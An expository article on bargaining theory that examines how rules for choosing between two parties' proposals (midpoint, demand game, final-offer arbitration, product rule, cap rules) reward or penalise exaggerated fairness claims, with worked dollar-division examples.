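# Exaggerated fairness claims in bargaining protocols that choose among proposals

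## The bargaining problem and two conflicting ideas of a fair deal

In a bargaining problem, two parties can both gain by working together in more than one way, but they disagree about which way is best. A union and an employer negotiating a wage face one if both would lose from a strike. Economists from Cournot onward wrote about such situations, and *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave them the mathematical form that most later work uses.

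The parties often want a fair deal but have different ideas of what is fair. They can agree on a protocol in which each party names the outcome it considers fair and a rule turns the two proposals into a single result. In many such protocols, a party that names an outcome skewed in its own favor can get more than one that names what it really believes is fair. If both parties skew their claims, they can end up with no deal, even when several deals would have suited both.

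### The parts of a bargaining problem

In Nash's approach to bargaining between two parties, X and Y, the researcher lists every possible agreement, works out how much each party values it, and records it as a pair of numbers, the payoff to X followed by the payoff to Y. The analysis then uses only these payoffs, not the physical details of the deal. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets out this approach step by step.

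The feasible set contains all the pairs of payoffs that X and Y could reach together, including the expected payoffs from gambles. For example, a couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema can toss a coin, and each then expects the average of their own payoffs from the two outings. Because gambles are included, if two points belong to the set, so does every point on the straight line between them.

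The disagreement point gives the payoffs if there is no deal, and it is (0, 0) in the examples below. Kıbrıs stresses that either party can bring about this outcome alone, by refusing a deal, while every other outcome needs the consent of both.

The Pareto frontier is the outer edge of the feasible set, where neither party can gain unless the other loses. Two sensible parties both want to reach the frontier, but their interests conflict over where on it to settle. A party's fair point is the outcome on the frontier that it names as fair.

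### Why an equal split of the gains settles nothing

Payoffs here are utilities, numbers that record how a person ranks outcomes and gambles over outcomes. Nash pointed out that if a function u describes someone's preferences correctly, then so does au + b for any positive a. Setting the payoff from no deal at zero fixes b but leaves a arbitrary. Because utilities therefore have no natural unit, the parties can't identify a fair deal just by giving each side the same payoff.

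In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate over the tariff rate t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the Union. The Union's payoff is 1 − t and the country's is t, so the two are equal at a tariff of one half. Writing the Union's payoff as 2(1 − t) describes the same preferences in a smaller unit, but the payoffs are then equal at a tariff of two thirds. This leaves the Union markedly worse off, although only the unit of its payoff has changed.

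Some economists compare utilities across people. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) explains that this works best when the parties are dividing a resource and each party's utility stands for the amount of money it would pay for its share. Equality is then meaningful, but it can be defined in at least two ways. The parties can equalise what each gains over having no deal, or what each gives up compared with its best possible outcome, and the two usually lead to different divisions.

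Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, reports a real dispute of this sort. His company was negotiating with a partner 2,000 times its size, whose buying power could save $5 million on ingredients. The partner asked for $4 million, arguing that money mattered so little to it that only a lopsided split would give both sides a similar gain in utility. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little, the partner could give up the $4 million painlessly. Both sides appealed to equality, but each chose the version that gave it more money.

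### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for every bargaining problem. The two best-known solutions avoid the problem of units altogether.

The Nash solution is the feasible outcome (x, y) with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. When the disagreement point is (0, 0), that product is x · y. Doubling one party's numbers doubles every product, so the solution is still the same outcome.

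*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes the other solution. Let x* and y* be the best payoffs the two parties could each get from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the point on the frontier where x/x* = y/y*, so each party receives the same fraction of its best payoff. Changing the unit of one party's payoffs scales the numerator and denominator of its fraction equally, so this solution also still selects the same deal.

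Each solution follows from four conditions, called axioms, and the two solutions share three of them. The outcome must lie on the Pareto frontier, parties in equal positions must receive equal payoffs, and the choice of unit must not affect the outcome. For the fourth, Nash required that the parties keep the chosen outcome if some of the other possibilities disappear. Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected this condition and instead required that a party not end up worse off when new possibilities open up and the other side's best payoff stays the same.

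An example from Nalebuff shows how much the two ideas of a fair deal can differ. Abe and Bea are dividing one serving of broccoli, and without a deal neither gets any. Bea wants all of it, while Abe is full after two thirds. Each values every bite equally until full. If Abe's share is s, he gets a fraction 1.5s of his ideal and Bea gets 1 − s of hers.

- The Nash solution maximises 1.5s(1 − s), which gives s = 0.5. Each gets half the serving, so Abe has 75 percent of what he wanted and Bea has 50 percent.
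- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets 1.5s equal to 1 − s, which gives s = 0.4. Abe gets 40 percent of the serving, Bea gets 60 percent, and each has 60 percent of what he or she wanted.

The half-and-half answer depends on Nash's fourth condition. If Abe had wanted the whole serving, he and Bea would have been in identical positions and would have split it evenly. His smaller appetite only removes possibilities, and the even split is still available, so it remains the answer. Nalebuff finds this unsettling because Abe gets credit for giving up broccoli he never wanted. Someone on Abe's side could reply that his smaller appetite is a poor reason to give him a smaller share.

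The two solutions also give different tariffs in the negotiation once the candidate country dislikes risk, which Kıbrıs represents by changing its payoff to √t while leaving the Union's at 1 − t. The Nash solution puts the tariff at one third, with payoffs of about 0.67 for the Union and 0.58 for the country. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution puts it at about 0.38, with 0.62 for each. The Union prefers the first and the country the second, and each can cite a published theorem in its favour. Further mathematics cannot settle their disagreement, because it is over which axioms to accept.

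### Dividing a dollar

The simplest setting for studying protocols is the division of one dollar. X and Y get the dollar if they agree how to divide it and nothing if they do not, and each party's payoff is the money it receives. The feasible set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The Pareto frontier is the slanted side, where the shares add up to one dollar.

Both solutions recommend 50 cents each here, and Nash observed that his solution gives both parties the same money profit when money serves as a common measure of utility. The parties may still disagree about what is fair, because X may have done more of the work or Y may be poorer, and the numbers leave out such differences. Kıbrıs describes a weighted version of the Nash solution that can account for them by giving each party's gain an exponent that represents its bargaining power. With a weight of 0.6 on X and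 0.4 on Y, x^0.6 · y^0.4 is largest on the frontier at 60 cents for X and 40 for Y. Any division of the dollar is the solution under some set of weights.

X's fair point is (1 − b, b), where b is the share that X's idea of fairness leaves to Y. Y's fair point is (a, 1 − a), where a is the share that Y's idea of fairness leaves to X. Both a and b are concessions, so a large a means that Y is generous and a large b means that X is. Drawn as a line, the frontier runs from the upper left, where Y has everything, to the lower right, where X has everything. There are three cases, depending on the sum of a and b.

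When a + b is below 1, the parties make rival claims. Suppose a and b are both 0.4. X names (0.6, 0.4) and Y names (0.4, 0.6). Each claims 60 cents, so the claims add up to $1.20 and the parties dispute the 20 cents in the middle. As expected, X's point lies to the lower right of Y's.

**When a + b = 1, the parties agree.** If a and b are both 0.5, both parties name (0.5, 0.5). The split need not be even. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.3, both name (0.7, 0.3).

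**When a + b is above 1, each party is more generous than the other requires.** Let a and b both be 0.6. X names (0.4, 0.6) and Y names (0.6, 0.4). Each claims only 40 cents, which leaves 20 cents unclaimed. On the picture the points have swapped places, with X's now to the upper left. Any division that gives X between 40 and 60 cents meets both claims in full. Under some protocols that room for choice is a cause of failure, even though this looks like the easiest case of all.

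### Honest differences and strategic claims

Suppose X submits (0.6, 0.4). X may sincerely believe that it deserves 60 cents. Or X may think an even split is fair but have added 10 cents as a form of hardball, which means naming a fair point tilted toward oneself, or refusing to move from it, to get more.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) use "normative disagreement" to mean sincere disagreement between parties that follow different but reasonable standards for choosing among deals that benefit both. They studied it in computer programs trained separately and then made to play against each other. One program was built to cooperate and to punish opponents that did not. In one game, it treated some of its opponent's moves as cheating and punished them, although the opponent was following an impartial standard of its own. Cooperation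 improved when the researchers built programs that could switch between standards. But a program willing to follow either of two standards will end up following the other side's favourite whenever the other side accepts only that one.

Sincere and strategic claims about fairness are hard to separate in people, even within one person. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, ran bargaining experiments in which failure to settle led to a strike that cost both sides money. Negotiators' judgments of a fair outcome favored their own side, and the size of this bias strongly predicted how long the strikes lasted. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. A fairness claim that favors the person making it is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

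A party can also make a strategic claim when everyone accepts the same principle. Suppose that both sides have agreed to use the Nash solution, and that the candidate country's payoff is again √t. If the country reports its preferences truthfully, the tariff is one third. If it pretends not to mind risk and reports t, the tariff is one half by Kıbrıs's figures, which the country prefers. It gets this higher tariff without disputing the agreed rule, by misreporting preferences that only it can know.

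A protocol cannot distinguish these cases because its only input is what the parties submit. If a sincere X and a calculating X both submit the pair (0.6, 0.4), a fixed rule produces the same result for both. Any allowance a protocol makes for honest dissent is therefore also available to anyone who imitates an honest dissenter.

A designer can still control whether a party gains by pretending to hold a different idea of fairness. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a standard along these lines: against an opponent whose strategy stays fixed, a party should do worse by adopting an idea of fairness that favours it more. A designer can apply this standard without judging whether either party is sincere.

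The test for every protocol is how X's payoff changes when X lowers b and Y does not react. In the dollar example, X lowers b from 0.4 to 0.3, which moves its fair point from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.3), while Y's fair point and a stay fixed. If X's payoff rises, the protocol rewards exaggeration. If it stays the same, the safeguard is weak, because X is indifferent and may exaggerate anyway. Only a lower payoff gives X a reason to hold back. The result can change with the sum of a and b, so a protocol that does well on rival claims may still do badly when both parties are generous.

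## How the rule for choosing between proposals rewards exaggeration

In the dollar example, X claims 1 − b for itself and Y claims 1 − a. How much X gains by claiming an extra cent depends on the rule for choosing between their proposals. Some rules that look even-handed give both parties a reason to claim the whole dollar.

### Splitting the difference

The parties could settle on the midpoint between their fair points, or toss a coin and carry out the winner's proposal. A party values a gamble at its average payoff, so the two rules are worth the same to it. X gets 1 − b from its own proposal and a from Y's, for an average of (1 − b + a)/2.

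Each extra cent that X claims therefore brings it half a cent, whatever Y does. With a and b both at 0.4, X gets 50 cents. If it lowers b to 0.3, it gets 55. Lowering b helps X at every value of b, so X does best by claiming the whole dollar, and so does Y. Unequal weights don't remove this incentive, because if X's proposal wins with probability w, an extra cent brings X w cents, which is a gain for any w above zero.

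This exaggeration does no damage when the parties are only dividing a dollar, because the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which still adds up to the whole dollar. It does damage when the frontier bulges outward, as it often does when the parties care about different parts of a deal and can trade one part for another. Suppose the frontier is x² + y² = 1, X sincerely names (0.8, 0.6), and Y sincerely names (0.6, 0.8). The midpoint is (0.7, 0.7), very close to the best equal outcome of about 0.707 each. If X switches to (1, 0), the midpoint moves to (0.8, 0.4) and X is better off. Y then switches to (0, 1) for the same reason, and they end up with 0.5 each.

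Both have lost 0.2 compared with naming their honest views, but neither can recover any of it alone. If X went back to (0.8, 0.6) while Y kept claiming everything, X would drop to 0.4. The last stretch of exaggeration is also the most wasteful, because when X moves from (0.96, 0.28) to (1, 0), X gains 0.02 and Y loses 0.14.

### Offering several deals in turn

A party that fears deadlock might offer several deals along the frontier. Suppose X proposes (0.6, 0.4), then (0.5, 0.5), then (0.4, 0.6), and stops as soon as Y accepts. If Y knows the list and loses nothing by waiting, it refuses the first two and takes the third. Only the offer Y likes best affects the result, so X has a reason to remove it. Y has the same reason to shorten any list of its own. Once both have cut their lists down to their favourites, the lists may have no deal in common.

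The argument holds only if the parties lose nothing by waiting. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) describes the best-known model in which they do lose by waiting, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. The parties take turns proposing a split, and the pie shrinks after every refusal. Suppose it shrinks by a tenth each time. A proposer who keeps a share x must leave the other party as much as that party would get by refusing and proposing next, so 1 − x = 0.9x and x is about 53% of the pie. The other party accepts the first proposal because it would gain nothing by waiting. A more impatient party gets less. The result depends on who goes first and how much each party minds delay, not on what either considers fair.

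### Nash's demand game

Another way to discourage large claims is to give both parties nothing when their claims can't both be met. In the demand game from Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), X and Y state their demands at the same time. If the pair of demands lies in the feasible set, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get zero.

Each extra cent X demands now brings it a full cent as long as the two demands total no more than a dollar, but if they total more, X gets nothing. If Y demands 40 cents, X's best demand is 60, and if X demands 60, Y's best demand is 40. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing its demand alone. But the same reasoning applies to 50 and 50, to 90 and 10, and to every other pair that adds up to a dollar. Both parties demanding the whole dollar and getting nothing is also an equilibrium, since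 neither would gain by asking for less.

The threat of getting nothing deters X from demanding more than Y will leave, but X still has to guess how much that is. The threat also makes stubbornness valuable. If X can convince Y beforehand that it will demand 90 cents whatever Y does, Y must choose between 10 cents and nothing.

The parties may also choose their demands at random. Suppose that each demands either one third or two thirds of the dollar. The low demand always succeeds and brings one third. The high demand brings two thirds, but only if the other party makes the low one. A party will randomize only if both demands bring the same amount on average, so each party must make the low demand half the time. In a quarter of cases, both make the high demand and there is no deal. In another quarter, both make the low demand and a third of the dollar goes unclaimed. Each party receives one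 third on average, so a third of the dollar is lost.

Connell and Rasmusen's *Splitting a Pie* compares several ways of handling demands that add up to less than a dollar. If the parties ask for 20 and 30 cents, Nash's simple rule pays exactly that and leaves the other 50 cents undistributed. Dividing the whole dollar in proportion to the demands would give them 40 and 60 cents, and splitting the remainder evenly would give them 45 and 55. With an even split of the remainder, X's payoff is (1 − b + a)/2, the same as under the midpoint rule, so a modest claimant gains half a cent for each extra cent demanded until the demands add up to a dollar.

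Proportional sharing makes modest demands more attractive, because two parties who make them now share the whole dollar. By Connell and Rasmusen's formulas, parties who mix demands of one third and two thirds choose the lower one two thirds of the time. Talks then fail one time in nine instead of one in four. Talks fail much more often when the two demands are further apart, such as 64 percent of the time with demands of 10 and 90 cents.

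Connell and Rasmusen also find equilibria in which each party draws its demand from a range, such as 30 to 70 cents. In the 30-to-70 equilibrium, an even split is the most likely agreement, but many other splits occur and talks sometimes break down. They consider this pattern consistent with real bargaining, and it may be, but it only weakly supports the model because a game with so many equilibria can match almost any pattern.

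### Nash's smoothing argument

To justify picking one of the many equilibria, Nash replaced the sudden drop to zero with a steep slope. Demands inside the feasible set always succeed, while those outside it succeed with a probability h that falls quickly toward zero with distance from the set. X now tries to maximize x · h, and Y tries to maximize y · h.

The pair of demands that maximizes x · y · h is an equilibrium. X cannot raise x · h by changing only its own demand, because that would also raise x · y · h, which is already at its maximum. The same is true for Y. As the slope gets steeper, these demands approach the feasible point with the largest x · y, which is the Nash solution.

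Lopsided demands don't last when X and Y split a dollar. If X demands 60 cents and Y demands 40, an extra cent raises X's payoff by a sixtieth and Y's by a fortieth. If that cent adds the same risk of failure whoever demands it, Y has more reason to demand it. Their incentives are equal only at 50 cents each.

Nash's result depends heavily on his choice of slope. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, quote an early objection by Luce and Raiffa, who accepted the mathematics but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Duman and Trockel's own result strengthens this objection. If overclaiming reduces one party's prospects faster than the other's, the same argument selects a weighted Nash solution. Every division that gives both parties something is selected under exactly one set of weights. Nash got an equal result because he assumed that excessive demands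 hurt both parties equally, and parties who disagree about fairness could just as well disagree about that.

A gradual risk of failure can still restrain greed. In Rasmusen's own model, the parties choose how tough to be instead of naming a demand. Toughness wins a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely, and the party with the larger share has more to lose if talks fail. The only equilibrium is an even split. In his first example, the chance of a breakdown is the sum of the two toughness levels divided by 12, and each party's share is its own level divided by that sum. Both choose a level of 3, so talks fail half the time. Rasmusen shows that the failure rate can be arbitrarily small if the risk climbs more sharply at high levels of toughness. Like Nash, he treats the two parties symmetrically from the start.

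### Letting a judge choose between final offers

The parties can also bring in an arbitrator. If they expect the arbitrator to split the difference, both should inflate their claims, as under the midpoint rule. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, cites the American Arbitration Association's statement that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5 percent of cases. That figure comes from an organisation that offers arbitration, and it does not show how inflated the claims were.

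In final-offer arbitration, the judge must choose one of the two proposals as it stands, with no splitting between them, and picks the one closer to the judge's own view. Major League Baseball uses the method for players' salaries. Because an extreme proposal is likely to lose, both parties move toward the judge's view, but their offers remain well apart.

Let z be the share that the judge thinks X should have. The parties don't know z, but they agree on how likely its possible values are. F(t) is the probability that z is below t, and f is the corresponding density, which is high where the judge's view is most likely to fall. X proposes to keep x, and Y proposes to leave X the smaller share y. The judge chooses X's proposal if z is above the midpoint M = (x + y)/2, so X expects to get

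x · (1 − F(M)) + y · F(M).

Suppose X raises its claim slightly. It gains whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1 − F(M). But the midpoint also rises by half as much, which lowers its chance of winning at the rate f(M)/2, and each loss costs it x − y. X's best claim balances the two effects:

1 − F(M) = (x − y) · f(M)/2.

Y faces the same trade-off from the other side, so its best proposal satisfies

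F(M) = (x − y) · f(M)/2.

The right-hand sides are identical, so F(M) must equal one half. The midpoint between the offers is therefore the median m of the judge's possible views, and the gap between the offers is

x − y = 1/f(m).

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, f(m) is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the gap is about 2.5 standard deviations and each offer is about 1.25 standard deviations from the median.

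Suppose the judge's view is centred on an even split, with a standard deviation of 8 cents. The two proposals are then about 20 cents apart, so each party claims 60 cents. If Y keeps to its offer, which leaves X 40 cents, X's prospects depend on its own claim as follows.

| X claims | Chance that the judge picks X's offer | X's average share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 73% | 47 cents |
| 60 cents | 50% | 50 cents |
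| 70 cents | 27% | 48 cents |
| 80 cents | 11% | 44 cents |
| $1 | under 1% | 40 cents |

An X who sincerely believes in an even split and proposes it loses 3 cents on average by being honest. X's average share rises as X's claim increases to 60 cents, then falls if X claims more. The parties can safely claim more when the judge is less predictable. If the judge's view has a standard deviation of 16 cents, each party claims about 70 cents. If the judge's view is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a dollar, both claim the whole dollar, as they do under a coin toss.

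The formula for the gap doesn't include the parties' own ideas of fairness. If both expect the judge to favour 70 cents for X, their offers will be on either side of 70, even if both privately think an even split is right.

The parties can use the same calculation to decide whether to settle before the hearing. In equilibrium each offer wins half the time, so X gets m on average from a hearing. Settling at m gives both parties the same average result without the fees. Parties who don't mind risk save only the fees, but a risk-averse party also benefits from avoiding an uncertain outcome.

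Optimism can easily eliminate this narrow margin. Suppose a hearing costs each side 2 cents. X expects to win 53 cents, but Y expects X to win 47. X will accept no less than 51 and Y will offer no more than 49, so they go to the judge. The negotiators in Thompson and Loewenstein's experiments, whose ideas of a fair settlement favored their own side, would be prone to this kind of mistake.

### Choosing the proposal with the larger product

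A fixed formula can choose between proposals in place of a judge. In *Multiagent Systems*, a set of lectures on negotiation between computer programs, Endriss (2006) describes a one-round protocol. Each party proposes a deal, and the proposal with the larger product of the two parties' payoffs wins. A coin toss settles ties.

In the dollar example with a and b both at 0.4, each proposal has a product of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and a coin toss gives X 50 cents on average. If X claims 70 cents, its product drops to 0.21, Y's proposal wins, and X gets 40 cents. X does better by claiming 59 cents, which has a product of 0.2419 and wins outright. Y can answer by claiming 58 cents, which has a product of 0.2436. They can keep undercutting each other until both propose (0.5, 0.5), which has the highest possible product, 0.25.

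On the curved frontier x² + y² = 1, the same undercutting leaves each party with about 0.707, so they recover what they lost under the midpoint rule.

A more gradual protocol, which Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin named the Monotonic Concession Protocol, reaches the same outcome. Both parties make proposals in each round, and each may then offer the other something better or stand firm. If both stand firm, there is no deal. Under a strategy that goes back to the economist Frederik Zeuthen in 1930, each party divides what it would lose by accepting the other's proposal by what it would lose if talks failed. The party with the smaller ratio concedes.

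Suppose X proposes (0.9, 0.1) and Y proposes (0.3, 0.7). X would lose 0.6 of its 0.9, or 67 percent, by accepting Y's proposal, while Y would lose 0.6 of its 0.7, or 86 percent, by accepting X's. X therefore has less reason to risk failure, and it concedes just enough to reverse the comparison, by claiming a little under 0.7. A line of algebra shows that the party that would lose the smaller fraction is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product of shares. The concessions therefore stop at the largest product, as John Harsanyi proved in 1956.

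Endriss points out a weakness at the last step of Zeuthen's strategy. Two deals can tie for the largest product, as happens when the parties divide 99 indivisible one-cent coins and must choose between 50–49 and 49–50. Under Zeuthen's strategy, both parties concede, although one concession would be enough. A party that expects the other to concede does better by standing firm, but if both do this, they fail to agree over one coin and lose all 99. The one-round protocol avoids this problem with its coin toss.

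But undercutting protects a party only against an opponent who asks for too much, so the one-round protocol can reward exaggeration when both parties are generous. Let a and b both be 0.6, so that X proposes (0.4, 0.6) and Y proposes (0.6, 0.4). The products tie, and X gets 50 cents on average. If X instead claims 70 cents so that its proposal loses, it gets 60 cents under Y's proposal.

The formula also requires both parties' true payoffs, and a party can profit by disguising its own, as the candidate country did by hiding its dislike of risk. Endriss gives an example from Rosenschein and Zlotkin's work in which no one lies about preferences. Ann and Bob each have letters for the same two addresses, one 2 miles from the post office and the other 1 mile away in a different direction. Each would walk 6 miles to deliver to both addresses alone. If they share the work, whoever takes the far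 address saves 2 miles and whoever takes the near one saves 4. The product of their savings is the same either way, so they toss a coin, and each saves 3 miles on average.

Now suppose Bob hides his letter for the near address. He appears to have only the far delivery, so he seems to gain nothing by making that trip for both of them. The formula sends Ann to the far address and Bob to the near one, where he also delivers the hidden letter. He saves 4 miles for certain. He can get the same result by inventing a letter for somewhere beyond the near address.

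Peitler's protocol addresses inflated claims more directly. He rescales each party's payoffs so that failing to reach a deal counts as 0 and the party's best possible deal counts as 1, and he looks for the deal with the largest sum of rescaled payoffs. Each party proposes a deal and states how much it is worth to every party on this scale. If the proposals differ, the one with the largest stated total goes forward. Each party in turn may then accept the deal or take the payoff stated for it. If a party takes the payoff, everyone else gets nothing. For example, if X claims that a deal is worth 0.8 to Y when it is worth 0.6, Y takes the 0.8 and X gets nothing.

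This penalizes overstatement, but it doesn't settle how to divide the dollar. Every full division of a dollar sums to 1, so all of them are equally good by Peitler's standard. Any division that gives both parties something can be an equilibrium, as in the demand game.

### Penalising the greedier claim

Other rules target the larger claim directly. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor studied changes to the dollar game that penalise greed, and Rasmusen mentions a version by Anbarci in which, if the two claims add up to more than a dollar, the larger one shrinks more.

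Under a particularly strict penalty, when the claims total more than a dollar, the party with the smaller claim gets it in full and the other gets the rest. If the claims are equal, the parties split the dollar equally. If both claim 60 cents, each gets 50. If X then raises its claim to 70, it gets 40, and if it instead lowers its claim to 59, it gets 59. Undercutting again drives both claims down to 50 cents. As long as both parties claim at least half, the payments are the same as under the product rule, because on a straight frontier the smaller claim has the larger product.

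At 50 cents each, though, exaggerating carries no penalty. If Y claims 50 and X claims 60, X still gets the remaining 50, the same as if it had not exaggerated.

### Proposing sets of outcomes

In Echenique and Núñez's *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (2026), the parties propose sets of outcomes. X offers a set, and Y may choose any outcome in it. If Y refuses, Y must offer a set at least as large as X's, and X must choose from it.

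To see how this restrains X, suppose the outcomes are all the ways to divide the full dollar, and the size of a set is its length along the frontier. If X offers only the divisions that give it 70 cents or more, the set covers 30 percent of the frontier. Y refuses and offers the 30 percent of the frontier it likes best, in which X gets at most 30 cents. If X offers every division that gives it at least 20 cents, Y accepts and chooses the division that gives X exactly 20. X does best by offering every division that gives it 50 cents or more. Y's favourite in that set is the even split, and Y would do no better by refusing, since it would then have to offer X half of the frontier.

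Echenique and Núñez prove a general version of this result. They score an outcome for each party by the fraction of all possible outcomes that the party likes no better than that one, and they define a compromise as an outcome that maximizes the lower of the two scores. Under mild conditions, parties who know each other's preferences and think ahead will always reach a compromise. Whoever sets up the protocol doesn't need to know those preferences, so the parties have no report to falsify. The outcome still depends on their real preferences, however. When the parties dislike unequal divisions, the one that feels more guilt about being ahead usually gets the smaller share.

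Neither party can walk away in this protocol, whereas in a bargaining problem either side can insist on the disagreement point. Y can refuse X's set, but X must then choose from Y's set. Echenique and Núñez leave a version with an outside option to future work, along with any test on real negotiators.

The parties also need to agree on how to measure a set. If they gave half the total weight to divisions in which X gets less than 60 cents, the same protocol would end at 60 cents for X and 40 for Y. Echenique and Núñez show that any efficient outcome in which neither party gets its favourite is a compromise under some measure. They suggest using a measure that people already accept as natural, but parties who disagree about fairness may well disagree about the measure too.

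### Where the standard of fairness comes from

Suppose X did most of the work, and both parties sincerely believe X should get 70 cents of a dollar. If both propose (0.7, 0.3), the product rule selects that division. But Y can instead propose to keep 69 cents and leave X 31. The product of these shares is 0.2139, which is higher than 0.21, so Y's proposal wins. Y has more than doubled its share by abandoning a division that both thought fair. The strict penalty on larger claims rewards Y in the same way. X's only defence is to move toward an even split as well.

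The product rule restrains exaggeration because it measures both proposals against the Nash solution. Parties who accept that solution have no reason to complain, but a party that believes in Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, or in payment according to work, has no way to make that view affect the choice. Weights could move the winning point to 70–30, but the parties would have to agree on the weights first. Endriss raises this difficulty when he asks why anyone should accept such a protocol.

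Final-offer arbitration can respect the 70–30 view if the judge shares it and both parties know this. The standard then comes from the judge, and the parties compete to predict it. Without a trusted judge or an agreed formula, they need a rule that uses only their two fair points. One example is a cap rule, under which each party limits only what the other may receive.

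## Limiting each side to what the other's fair point allows

Under a cap rule, a party's fair point sets a maximum for the other side's payoff but no minimum for its own. X accepts any outcome that gives Y no more than b, Y accepts any outcome that gives X no more than a, and they carry out the best outcome that both accept.

The approach grew out of *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, in which Yudkowsky looked for deals that fall between a party's fair point and no deal.

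### Accepting an unfair deal only if the other side loses too

Yudkowsky's example is a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that can read each other's code, which lets them make binding agreements. In each round, each program gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over four rounds, the programs total (12, 12) if they always cooperate. Without a deal, both defect every round and total (8, 8).

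Suppose the second program will cooperate in three of the four rounds, but only if the first cooperates in all of them. The payoffs would be (9, 14). The first program would gain 1 over no deal by accepting, but Yudkowsky argues that it should refuse. If it accepted, other programs that read its code would offer it this deal instead of (12, 12).

This approach assumes that each party already has a standard for picking a fair point on the Pareto frontier, but does not specify that standard. A party should accept less than it would get at its own fair point only if the other side also gets less than it would there. If bargaining fails, a party should fall below its no-deal payoff only if the other side does too, which rules out giving in to blackmail.

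Suppose the first program considers (12, 12) fair and the second sincerely believes in (11, 13). The first refuses (11, 13), because accepting it would reward others for skewing their ideas of fairness. But it can accept (10, 11), which both programs consider unfair but prefer to (8, 8). The second program then gets 11, less than the 12 it could have had by agreeing to (12, 12), so it gains nothing by disagreeing. The second program can also accept (10, 11), because the first gets 10, less than the 11 that the second considers fair.

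These figures are illustrative. In this game, a program that gives up 3 can pass on only 2 to the other, so (11, 13) is slightly out of reach. The same argument applies to any pair of rival fair points.

Yudkowsky adds that a party must count everything the other side ends up with. A seller who thinks a buyer's price is too low might accept the price but sell only half as many paperclips, so the buyer loses on balance. The penalty fails if the buyer can get the other half elsewhere on the same terms.

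### The flat cap

Many deals meet Yudkowsky's condition, so the parties still need a way to choose one. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed that each party receive the payoff that the other's fair point gives it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first program's fair point gives the second program 12, and the second program's fair point gives the first 11. The result is (11, 12), which both prefer to (10, 11).

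In the dollar example with rival claims, X won't let Y have more than b and Y won't let X have more than a. The outcomes that both accept form a rectangle with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (a, b). Both parties do best at (a, b), so they settle there. This is the componentwise minimum of the two fair points, which gives each party the smaller of its payoffs at those points.

X's payoff is a, which only Y controls. If a and b are both 0.5 and X lowers b to 0.4, X still gets 50 cents, while Y's payoff drops from 50 cents to 40. Under the midpoint rule, X would have gained 5 cents.

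The parties waste money whenever they disagree. If a and b are both 0.4, each gets 40 cents and a fifth of the dollar is lost. In general the loss is 1 − a − b, the amount in dispute. Two honest parties with these views would have lost nothing under the midpoint rule. Armstrong pointed out that they could then negotiate over what is left, for example by each offering to move toward the middle if the other does.

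Another commenter suggested giving the disputed money to a third person, Charlie. If Alice and Bob disagree, each still gets what the other considers fair, and Charlie gets the remaining 20 cents. No money is wasted, and neither Alice nor Bob gains directly by claiming more. But Alice could secretly agree with Charlie to claim more and share the proceeds. The commenter proposed reducing the payments enough to make bribes unprofitable, or bringing in more people to make bribes harder to arrange. Neither measure helps with a deal that has to include everyone, because no outsider is left to take the money.

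### The sloped cap

Under a flat cap, exaggerating neither helps nor hurts X. Yudkowsky wanted exaggeration to leave a party worse off. In his version, each party lists outcomes that start at its own fair point and get worse for both sides at every step, such as (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Each step in this example lowers the payoff of the party that wrote the list by 2 and the other side's by 1. If the split is becoming too lopsided, a party can end its list well before the no-deal payoffs and reject any deal beyond that point. Yudkowsky expects the two to meet somewhere in the middle unless one party has a completely skewed idea of fairness.

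A sloped cap is a continuous version of such a list. For every cent by which X falls short of its fair point, X lowers the maximum it will allow Y by s cents, where s is between 0 and 1. The slope in Yudkowsky's list is one half, and a slope of zero gives the flat cap. His post has no formula for the point where two sloped caps meet, but one follows from writing out what each party accepts:

X accepts (x, y) if y ≤ b − s(1 − b − x).

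Y accepts (x, y) if x ≤ a − s(1 − a − y).

The expression 1 − b − x is X's shortfall, and 1 − a − y is Y's. The best outcome for both is the one at which both conditions hold exactly. Substituting one equation into the other gives

x = (a − s(1 − b))/(1 − s) and y = (b − s(1 − a))/(1 − s).

When the parties agree, a + b = 1 and the formula returns (a, b), so neither side loses anything to the slope. When their claims conflict, raising X's claim, 1 − b, lowers X's payoff. If either payoff is negative, the caps don't meet and there is no deal.

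Suppose both parties start from an even split, s is 0.1, and X then claims 60 cents, so a is 0.5 and b is 0.4. X gets (0.5 − 0.06)/0.9, or 48.9 cents, and Y gets (0.4 − 0.05)/0.9, or 38.9 cents. X loses 1.1 cents by exaggerating, while Y, who didn't exaggerate, loses 11.1 cents. Y's loss is always 1/s times X's, here ten times, so a small penalty for the party that exaggerates comes with a much larger loss for the other. If X claims more than 95 cents, the caps don't meet and both get nothing.

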